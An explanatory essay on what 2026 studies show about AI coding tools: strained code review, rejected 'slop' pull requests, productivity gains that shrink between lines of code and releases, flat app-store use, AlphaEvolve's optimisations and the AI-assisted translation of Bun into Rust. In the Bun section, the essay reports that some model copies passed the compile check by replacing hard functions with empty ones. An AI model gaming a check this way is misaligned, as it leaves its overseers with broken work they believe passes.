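The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, though the number of such pull requests still grew by a factor of about 1.7, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests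 a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

These figures support the idea that people have limited attention for review. The company still merged far more code, because it let much of it through with an AI review or a silent approval. Pull requests that got a written human comment waited longer. The slowest tenth of them took at least 114 hours from first edit to merge at the peak, compared with about 63 before the surge and about 73 in 2026.

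He and colleagues describe their results as "an upper envelope" because the company was unusually well placed to gain from AI. It was young, did not limit spending on AI tools, and had many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

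### What merge and revert rates can show

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly. A sudden, large drop in the quality of AI-written code would have sharply reduced merges if reviewers were still stopping bad work, or increased reverts if they let it through and it soon broke. Neither happened, which is evidence against such a drop.

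The merge rate is weak evidence by itself, though, because a project can merge code that nobody has looked at closely, as the study of performance fixes found. The small drop in the rate also matters more to reviewers because the average developer's pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. If the two merge rates apply to those averages, the number that failed to merge rose from about two a month to between six and seven.

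Reverts measure quality better because they happen after the merge, but somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. A security hole or tangled code that makes the next feature harder to build may not lead to a revert for years, if ever. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no records of reported faults, so they can't say whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is modest evidence that the new code didn't cause the rise in fixes.

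Other companies also review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives review rates for 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of these people were already working with little review. Review comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of code.

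### Submissions that maintainers call slop

Anyone can send an open-source project a pull request, but its maintainers can't hire more reviewers. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", a term for low-value AI output, or with similar words such as "ai spam". After removing false matches, they found 1,786 in 76 projects. Maintainers had merged 11 of these, or 0.6%, and half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six hours.

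Such cases were rare until mid-2025, then rose to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and stayed near that level through July. The machine-learning library Transformers and the command-line toolkit Click account for 42% of the total. The median affected project had only four or five cases in two years.

The researchers also read the discussions and recorded the reasons maintainers gave. A pull request could have several reasons, and the table lists only some of them.

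| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-written | 117 |
| Change was pointless | 92 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| Could not be built | 42 |

Build failures, which a computer can detect by itself, are among the less common reasons for closure. To identify many of the others, a person has to know something about the project. The two outlying projects account for 339 of the 439 unexplained closures. Raskin and colleagues suggest fatigue or a policy of not replying to such submissions as possible explanations.

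The 0.6% merge rate can't be generalized to all AI submissions, because the researchers selected pull requests that maintainers had already judged to be bad. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked at 8,106 bug fixes by five coding agents, from the same collection that Ehsani and colleagues used. Maintainers had merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging, and the rest were still open. They examined 326 of the closed ones. Only 23% had failed tests, builds or deployment, which automatic checks can catch. Another 15% were incorrect or incomplete fixes, and 22% addressed a fault that another pull request had already fixed. Sixteen had gone through review and revision before maintainers rejected them, which is probably the kind of rejection that takes the most maintainer time.

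The slop count is a lower bound, because most maintainers may close unwelcome AI submissions without labeling them. Fewer than 1% of the 10,000 projects had a case, so the study is better evidence of a fast-growing problem in some projects than of a widespread one. The count also depends on maintainers' judgement of what is slop. A maintainer who closes a pull request because it looks AI-written, or because the contributor's account is new, saves time but will sometimes reject good work. Contributors protested in 4.1% of cases, though a newcomer whose work was sound may leave without protesting.

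### What reviewers want besides a passing check

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked reviewers when they would spend time on AI-written work. Their 239 respondents came from 31 countries, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. In one block of questions, respondents considered eight kinds of change that had passed the automatic checks, from documentation updates to security-sensitive code. They rated how willing they would be to proceed without further explanation, once for a human author and once for an AI author. Because each person rated both, a difference between the two can't come from one group of reviewers being stricter than the other.

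Respondents did not reject AI-written work as such, but their willingness to spend time on it depended on more than the automatic checks. They wanted a change of limited scope, a reason for it that made sense in the project, evidence of testing beyond those checks, an author who answers questions, and someone to look after the code once it was merged. Rahman and colleagues call the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing "reviewability debt", a useful name for part of R. A correct change can carry a lot of this debt if its author can't explain it, and an unfinished one may carry little if its author says clearly what is missing.

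Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and people annoyed about AI submissions may have been more likely to answer. The researchers recruited by email from selected open-source projects and through LinkedIn, so we can't use the answers to estimate a rate for all reviewers.

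Review records give mixed evidence on how much extra work AI-written code takes to review. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no extra rounds of revision. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Both results suggest that such code takes somewhat more work to review, though not several times more. At He and colleagues' company, growth in volume added much more to reviewers' workload than the extra time per change.

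### Automating the review, or doing less of it

People who expect AI to take over review as well can point to the same company, where AI reviewers covered most pull requests by 2026 and crude measures of quality held steady. In the measurability model, if computers verify the work, the cost of verification also falls as computing power grows, and the gap closes. Catalini, Hui and Wu object that an AI checker tends to miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. They therefore multiply the drift away from what people intended by a factor that they assume is much greater than 1.

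An AI reviewer misses more faults when it tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and the reviewer normally catches 80% of faults. If its mistakes are unrelated to the author's, two faulty changes get through. If it cannot detect half of the faults because it would have made the same mistakes, those five get through, plus one of the other five, for a total of six. A reviewer based on a different model, or one that runs the code instead of only reading it, would probably share fewer mistakes with the author. Even a reviewer that found every fault could not tell that the maintainers had decided against a feature unless someone had written the decision down.

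Another reply is that reviewers can lower their standards without much harm. Before the company set its target, about 61% of its pull requests received no written comment from a human reviewer, so the old system was less thorough than it sounds. For many changes, review isn't worth the money. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, a reviewer would catch half of such faults, and review costs $30. If the fault would cost the company $500, review saves $12.50 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company should skip it. If the fault would cost $10,000, review saves $250 on average. The budget B should therefore vary with what could go wrong, and a company that reviews every change equally uses some of its reviewers' time badly.

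This argument holds only if someone knows beforehand which changes are risky and the company pays for the damage. If customers bear the loss from a leaked password, the company's B will be too low. The arithmetic also leaves out what reviewers learn about a system by reading changes to it. If they stop, the next serious fault may take longer to find. The company's records end in April 2026, too early to show such effects.

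Review can also take less of the reviewer's time if the person submitting the work does more of the checking. Some projects already close a pull request automatically when its description contains no proof of testing. According to a survey of policies that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects have rules on AI contributions, and 74% of those require human involvement. Such rules move the work of checking back to the contributor, but they work less well when an agent can write the explanation and produce the evidence as easily as it wrote the code.

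Reviewing less is easier to defend inside a company than in an open-source project. An employee who submits a bad change is still there the next week, so a colleague who approves it unread can rely on the employee to explain and repair it. A maintainer who merges a stranger's unread patch may have to look after it alone for years. This could explain why the company that He and colleagues studied merged more unread work, while some of the projects in the slop study refuse unread work within hours.

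## From finished code to software that people use

After a change is merged, the project still has to publish a new version, and people have to find it, install it and prefer it to what they already had. These steps are part of U, the probability that someone uses the result, in the formula for expected value. Outsiders can track most of these steps because public code sites record each stage of production and app stores record how many people download the product.

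### Comparing developers with those of a year earlier

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced this route for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code. They estimated the effects of three kinds of AI coding tool. Autocomplete, which arrived with GitHub Copilot in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents, such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, work on a task alone and return a pull request.

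To learn when each developer had started, the researchers used confidential Copilot records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and public traces left by other tools. For instance, Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first change to such a file marks the start.

People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a careless comparison would attribute the extra work to the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. They chose the developer whose number of commits (saved bundles of changes) in the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. For tools known only from subscription records, both developers needed a commit and a pull request in the matching week. The researchers went back a year because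 a developer who seems not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately.

They then compared each person's output with their own earlier output. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10, while the matched developer went from 4 to 5 a year before, the adopter's output is 2.5 times its earlier level and the match's is 1.25 times. The estimated gain is the difference, 125%. The main results average these gains over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed.

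### Gains that shrink on the way to a release

Each row of the table is one stage further from writing the code. A release is a numbered version that a project publishes for its users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
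| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the gains in the others. For lines of code, gains of 228%, 741% and 658% add up to 1,627%, which brings the total to 17.3 times the starting level. News reports quote figures from different columns. The increases of 180% in commits and 30% in releases are for all the tools together, while the increases of 741% in lines, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases are for interactive agents alone. The combined figures don't describe any one group of people, because the autocomplete results come from 2022 adopters and the agent results from 2025 adopters. Releases have no separate figure for autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release by themselves.

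Lines of code are a poor starting point for judging how much of the gain disappears, because agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same job. Code length affects commits and pull requests less, but interactive agents still raised commits by 109% and releases by only 20%.

The 20% is an average of very different results. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, about 1% among those who adopted Copilot's interactive agent, and not at all among those who adopted Codex. These differences may reflect the users' skill as much as the tools, and the study can't separate the two.

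These figures also average each developer's percentage gain, so a beginner's gain counts as much as a professional's. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. When Demirer and colleagues split the adopters of agents into ten groups by their earlier output, releases rose 59% in the group that had released least and fell by a statistically insignificant 1% in the group that had released most. Total output may therefore have grown less than the headline percentages suggest.

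The measure of releases counts, for each week, how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the previous 12 weeks published at least one release. A developer who joins a quarter more projects would probably score higher even if no project published more often. But a project that published five releases in one week counts once, and a release with twice as many new features counts the same as any other.

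### Developers who adopted something else

If the method works, a tool with no AI in it should show little lasting effect. Demirer and colleagues tested two such tools, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription that had no AI features in 2022. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and a developer's first use of it leaves a trace much like the first use of Claude Code does. Activity jumped after people adopted either tool, then dropped within about five weeks. Commits among Docker users settled 23% above the old level, and the gain for GitHub Pro was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

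Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat its effect as an upper limit on what busy periods alone could produce. Subtracting it from the gain for interactive agents still leaves about 86% more commits. Docker users' releases rose 12%, so only about 8 of the 20 percentage points remain for releases.

Autocomplete does less well in this comparison. Docker users changed 183% more lines of code, close to autocomplete's 228%, and Docker's gains in files, pull requests and releases were larger than autocomplete's. Demirer and colleagues write that the two ordinary tools had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every stage, which is true of interactive agents but not of autocomplete.

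Other evidence suggests the effect on coding is real. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and earlier field experiments that randomly assigned access to autocomplete found a gain of about 26%, close to the 36% here. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain stabilised while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. A temporary busy spell would be unlikely to coincide with a model's release.

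### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the idea of a weak link, which economists including Michael Kremer and Charles Jones developed. If a product needs several stages, the slowest one limits output. In software, lines of code become files, files become commits, and so on up to a release. At each stage a person adds effort, such as deciding whether the pieces fit together.

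How much a gain at one stage helps the next depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like a recipe in which extra flour is useless without extra eggs. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can largely replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between the code from one stage and the human effort at the next, which is much closer to the recipe case.

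As an example with equal shares, let x be the amount of code arriving at a stage, compared with its old level, and keep human effort fixed at 1. Output is then

Y = (0.5x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (σ − 1)/σ with σ = 0.25. When x is 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code makes the first term 0.0625, so the bracket is 0.5625 and Y is about 1.21, a gain of 21%. With ten times the code, the first term almost vanishes and the gain is about 26%. The gain can't exceed roughly that, because the 0.5 that stands for human effort remains however much code is added, and 0.5^(−1/3) is about 1.26. If people also doubled their effort, output would double.

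The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, as the table shows for the same equal shares.

| Elasticity (σ) | Code doubles | Code rises tenfold | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | no limit |

A small increase in code has fairly similar effects in every row, so predicting the effect of a huge increase requires a good estimate of σ.

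The computer-science blog post *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (muratbuffalo, 2026) restates the model as Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. If the part that takes half of the running time becomes ten times faster, the total time falls from 1 to 0.55, so the program runs 1.82 times as fast. This matches the 82% in the row for σ = 0.5, where the formula is identical to Amdahl's law. An elasticity of 0.25 is therefore a stricter limit than Amdahl's law.

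### How well the model fits

The equal shares are for illustration. To match their data, Demirer and colleagues set the weight on the incoming code at 0.75 and the weight on human effort at 0.25, and they assumed that both these weights and σ are the same at every stage. They chose the values using autocomplete alone, because it acts only on the writing of code. Applying the formula five times in a row, starting from the measured gain in lines, produces these predictions:

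| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The model fits the autocomplete results well, but the researchers chose its two free values to make it fit. Its predictions for agents, which assume that the tool only increases the number of lines written, are far too low. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for the person who combines them. This seems likely. In the fitted model, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%.

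How much a tool increases releases therefore depends heavily on the stage where it enters the chain. With the fitted values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling the number of projects developers work on, the stage just before release, raises them by about 43%. An AI that only helped people prepare releases could achieve more than one that wrote unlimited code. Demirer and colleagues point out that each generation of tools has entered at later stages than the last, so the loss between code and releases may shrink.

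The elasticity estimate of 0.25 is uncertain. It depends heavily on how steeply the gains fall in the autocomplete results, and Docker's gains fall in a similar way, from 183% for lines to 68% for files and 23% for commits. Part of the pattern may come from how unevenly people write code from week to week. The model, which the researchers call highly stylised, also holds human effort fixed at every later stage, although a developer who saves an hour of typing can spend it on testing or design. The elasticity could also change as tools improve. The data therefore support the broad conclusion that extra code alone adds little to releases more strongly than they support the exact figure.

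LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) claims more in its title than its evidence supports. A 20% rise in releases, if it is real, would be a large gain for most industries, and it looks small only in comparison with the 741%.

### More apps and no more use

Because released software can still go unused, Demirer and colleagues gathered records from the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (which offers browser extensions) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. They used regular snapshots of each store, since a current list would omit apps that have disappeared. They excluded apps made by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which are often preinstalled.

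From 2023 to early 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. By April 2026, the number was about 100,000. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026, though this growth began before agents were common. New Google Play apps fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration, perhaps because its developers use AI less.

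To measure use, the researchers grouped apps by the month they appeared and added up each group's downloads over the apps' first three months. For Apple's store, which does not publish downloads, they counted ratings instead. If the extra apps had found users, these totals should have grown with the number of apps. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google, and Chrome's continued to fall.

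The share of new apps with almost no audience grew. On Apple's store, 79% of new apps got fewer than ten ratings in three months at the start of 2025, and 86% did by the end of the year. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. On Google Play, the share of new apps with at most 100 downloads rose less.

In the formula, the number of finished products rose, but the average value of U fell enough to cancel the increase. Demirer and colleagues contrast this with books. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, whom they cite, found that new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 and that average quality declined, but that readers still benefited from the extra choice. Demirer and colleagues find no sign of a similar benefit in the app stores.

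They also argue that the growing share of neglected apps rules out another benefit, in which people switch to apps that suit them better without using more apps in total, but the growing share is not enough to show this. The share of new iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so if the number of new apps rose by more than half, more apps reached ten ratings than before. For example, 21% of 40,000 apps is 8,400, while 14% of 80,000 is 11,200. Such a rise is likely given the rate at which Apple's store was adding apps. A few thousand more apps with small groups of satisfied users would be a modest but real gain, and it could occur while total ratings stayed level.

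Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat totals. The new apps may be worse, because AI makes an app easier to write but leaves the developer to test it, polish it and work out what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before but go unnoticed, because search rankings and recommendations can show people only so many apps, and people don't have more free time when there are more apps. Either explanation would produce more apps, the same total use and a larger share of apps with no audience, so the data can't distinguish between them.

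Better AI tools could fix poor apps, and agents could probably take over much of the testing and polishing. But better tools would do little to give users more attention, and by producing still more apps they would make each one harder to find. A store could test whether poor quality or limited attention is holding new apps back by promoting a random sample and recording whether people who tried the apps kept using them. Later data may also settle part of the question, because the records cover barely a year of agents and an app often needs several rounds of user feedback before it catches on.

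### Other counts from 2026

Python programmers share reusable code as packages through an index called PyPI. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) searched PyPI for signs that AI had led to much more software. They found no obvious increase in new packages, apart from spikes caused by spam and malware. Among the 1,500 most downloaded packages, the typical number of releases per package each year rose from five to six in 2022 and was back at five in 2025.

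Packages created after ChatGPT's release were indeed updated much more often, about 35 times a year for the typical package in 2023. But the increase was concentrated in packages about AI. Other packages followed a pattern closer to that of earlier years, when new packages were also updated more often than old ones. Gallagher and Dimmendaal, who build AI tools themselves, suggest that people who build such tools may be better at using them, or that money and enthusiasm have led to more hours of work on AI packages. They doubt that skill explains most of the difference.

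The count is a check on claims that developers have become ten or a hundred times as productive, but it can't rule out a gain of 20%. The most popular packages are mature, and many of their maintainers may prefer to publish on a steady schedule however fast they work. The data also end in 2025, shortly after that year's strongest models appeared.

Counts closer to the start of the chain do show a surge. Demirer and colleagues find that new public projects and merged pull requests on GitHub have grown faster than their earlier trend since the beginning of 2025, with merged pull requests accelerating more. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed or written over 5% of all public commits. CircleCI, which runs automatic checks on code, saw something similar in 28 million runs of its service. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports far more activity on side copies of projects, where developers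 try out changes, but a flat or falling flow of work into the main version. It lists product decisions, design reviews, security and legal compliance among the steps that hold work back.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied private companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Their sample covered more than 700 software companies and 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). They compared each company before and after it introduced AI tools. After agents arrived, lines of code rose 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23%. But the rate at which teams completed whole features, as recorded in their task-management systems, showed no statistically significant change.

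UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* adds that the size and complexity of those tasks didn't change either, which counts against the idea that teams were finishing bigger pieces of work. Its title is misleading because Chen and Stratton counted closed tasks and features, which a company may complete without releasing anything. A small gain is also possible, since the result wasn't statistically significant.

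These percentages are far smaller than the 741% for lines on GitHub. A company's total includes people who rarely use the agents, and it gives no extra weight to those who began with almost no output. Its code also has to serve paying customers. Still, the gain shrinks between code and finished features in the company data, as it does in the data on public projects, even though the samples and methods differ.

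Review accounts for part of that loss. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%, and the share that reviewers sent back for changes almost doubled. Jellyfish's early announcement of the research, based on a smaller sample of 500 companies, had said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Both findings could be true if reviewers caught the extra faults before merging, though Jellyfish also has a commercial interest in how customers see AI coding. The companies responded by increasing the share of employees who review code by 14%, a shift in effort that the weak-link model leaves out.

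### Replies from people who build software

Few of the replies to Demirer and colleagues dispute the figures. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* quotes Greg Jennings, an engineering executive at the software company Anaconda, who agrees that faster coding does not speed up testing and validation. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends that companies use smaller teams, which lose less time to coordination, and move people towards merging, publishing and maintaining software. He also sees room for AI to reduce the paperwork around approvals. In the model, all of these changes add effort at the later stages, where it has the most effect.

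His advice assumes the delay is inside the company. If people already have enough apps, a firm that publishes twice as often will still struggle to find more users.

It has become harder to measure how much AI speeds up individual tasks. METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools, is now out of date. In February 2026, METR wrote that its follow-up experiment was unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the results would understate the benefit. METR also could not reliably measure how long a task takes when a developer runs several agents at once. It thinks developers now gain more than they did in early 2025. There is therefore no good current figure for time saved on tasks to compare with the amount of software delivered.

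### Software that the counts leave out

Much of the world's software never appears on a public site. Banks, hospitals and factories run programs written for their own staff, and Demirer and colleagues have no data on these programs. Microsoft's records show that only about a quarter of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025 left a public trace of it. That group did 73% of their agent work in public, so the public record gives a fair picture of their output but little information about the other three-quarters of users.

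Internal software may behave quite differently from an app in a store because nobody has to discover it. The person who asks for a tool to reconcile invoices already has the problem and will use the tool as soon as it works. The task-management data that Chen and Stratton used cover work inside companies, but only software firms, and they show whether a team finished a feature, not whether anyone benefited from it. Programs that people now write for themselves with an agent and never publish don't need to be discovered either, and no store can record their value, such as an hour a week saved for the only user.

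None of these studies measures quality directly. Demirer and colleagues can infer it only from ratings and downloads, which also depend on marketing and luck. A release that introduces a fault still adds to the count, so releases could have risen while software got worse. AI could also have made each version better without increasing the number of releases. To find out whether software improved, researchers would need to follow particular changes after release and record how many people use the new feature, how often it fails and what it costs to maintain. Companies hold most of these records for their own products.

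## Tasks where passing the check is the value

A company that improves software it already runs doesn't have to find users for it. Sometimes it can also measure exactly what it wants, such as doing the same work on fewer machines. A solution that passes the check is then immediately valuable, so Wei's law is a fair guide to the value of AI's work as well as to what AI can do. Two well-documented cases are Google's AlphaEvolve and the translation of Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one language to another.

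### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which a person defines what counts as better and the system works out how to get there. The person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function. This function runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

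1. It picks an earlier program from its database as the parent, adds a few others for ideas, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change to the parent.
3. The system applies the change and scores the new program. The user can arrange the tests from easy to hard, so that bad versions fail cheaply.
4. It stores the new program with its score, and high-scoring programs become the parents of later ones.

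The database also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. A search needs thousands of proposals, and scoring each one can feasibly take about 100 hours of computing. The language model can be wrong most of the time, because a bad proposal only gets a low score. When the researchers stopped feeding the results back and gave the model the same starting program every time, it did significantly worse on the two mathematical problems they tested.

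### A scheduler and a kernel

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processors are idle, so the idle processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a better formula for ranking the machines that have room for a waiting job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory, the formula it found is

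score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free, m is only 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, leaving 2 processors and 8 GB free. On the second, it would have left 2 processors and 56 GB free, and much of that memory might have stayed idle.

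The evaluation function was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the formula prevents the waste of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had been in use for over a year by May 2025. A bad formula could have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg rules those machines out before ranking the rest.

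A kernel is a small program that performs one computation on a specialised chip. A kernel that multiplies two large matrices cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size, and scored each candidate by the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Changing the tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation, so here too the search could not produce a fast kernel with wrong answers. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time, since a 23% speed-up shortens its running time by about 19%. The work took days instead of the months engineers had needed.

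In ordinary machine learning, a system that does well only on its training problems is useless, because people already know those answers. Wei points out that when the goal is to solve one valuable unsolved problem, training and test are the same problem, so overfitting does no harm. This is right for his example of the smallest hexagon that holds eleven others, because nobody needs the solution to work for twelve. But Google's scheduler has to handle tomorrow's jobs, which will differ from last month's, so a formula that fitted accidents in the old records could do worse than the one it replaced. Google guarded against this by testing on new workloads, and it held back half of the matrix shapes to test the kernel rule.

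A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Google now uses it regularly in designing TPUs. In two days the system found better rules for managing caches (fast temporary storage), which had taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Google has a commercial interest in these claims, since the system has been generally available to its cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). The 2026 announcement also gives much less detail than the original paper about how the gains were measured. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some outside evidence that the method works. Its open-source system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, though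 this is not evidence about savings in daily use.

### Translating Bun in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Users download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun often crashed or leaked memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner thought translating Bun into Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not fix or add anything else, so the team would never have done it.

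In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner explains how he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from Zig to Rust in May. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model translated it, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

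The first complete translation did not work at all. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then started on Bun's tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the code. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices or, if his estimate is right, $55,000 for each year of engineering it replaced. That leaves out his own time, much of which he spent watching and correcting the process.

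The old program already provided nearly everything needed to make the rewrite worth doing. The Bun team writes its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Where the tests didn't cover something, the reviewing copies could compare the Rust code with the Zig original, which is a far more complete specification than the short issue in a SWE-bench problem. Bun had 22 million monthly downloads, so there was clear demand for it. In the formula for expected value, I (the match with what was intended) was high from the start, W (the worth of a solution) was already known, and U (the chance that someone uses the result) was close to 1, because the new version would replace the old one.

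Checking only that the code compiled would not have been enough. When Sumner told the model to get the code to compile, some copies replaced the difficult functions with empty ones, which also compile. He noticed and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

### What turned up after the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, a step placed inside an `assert`, a statement that checks a condition, always runs. The nearest Rust equivalent, `debug_assert!`, is removed from the version that users receive, along with any step inside it. The port lost a step that updated a list of files this way, which broke live reloading for some projects. Another fault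 cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. The port passed more than a million checks and still had faults, but 19 known ones is few for a program of this size. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version.

Others have confirmed parts of his account. Prisma, which runs customers' applications, found that in the old version a pool of database connections stopped working after a pause. Its engineer says the Rust version handled the same test perfectly. Anthropic moved Claude Code to the Rust version in June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy on his computer. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

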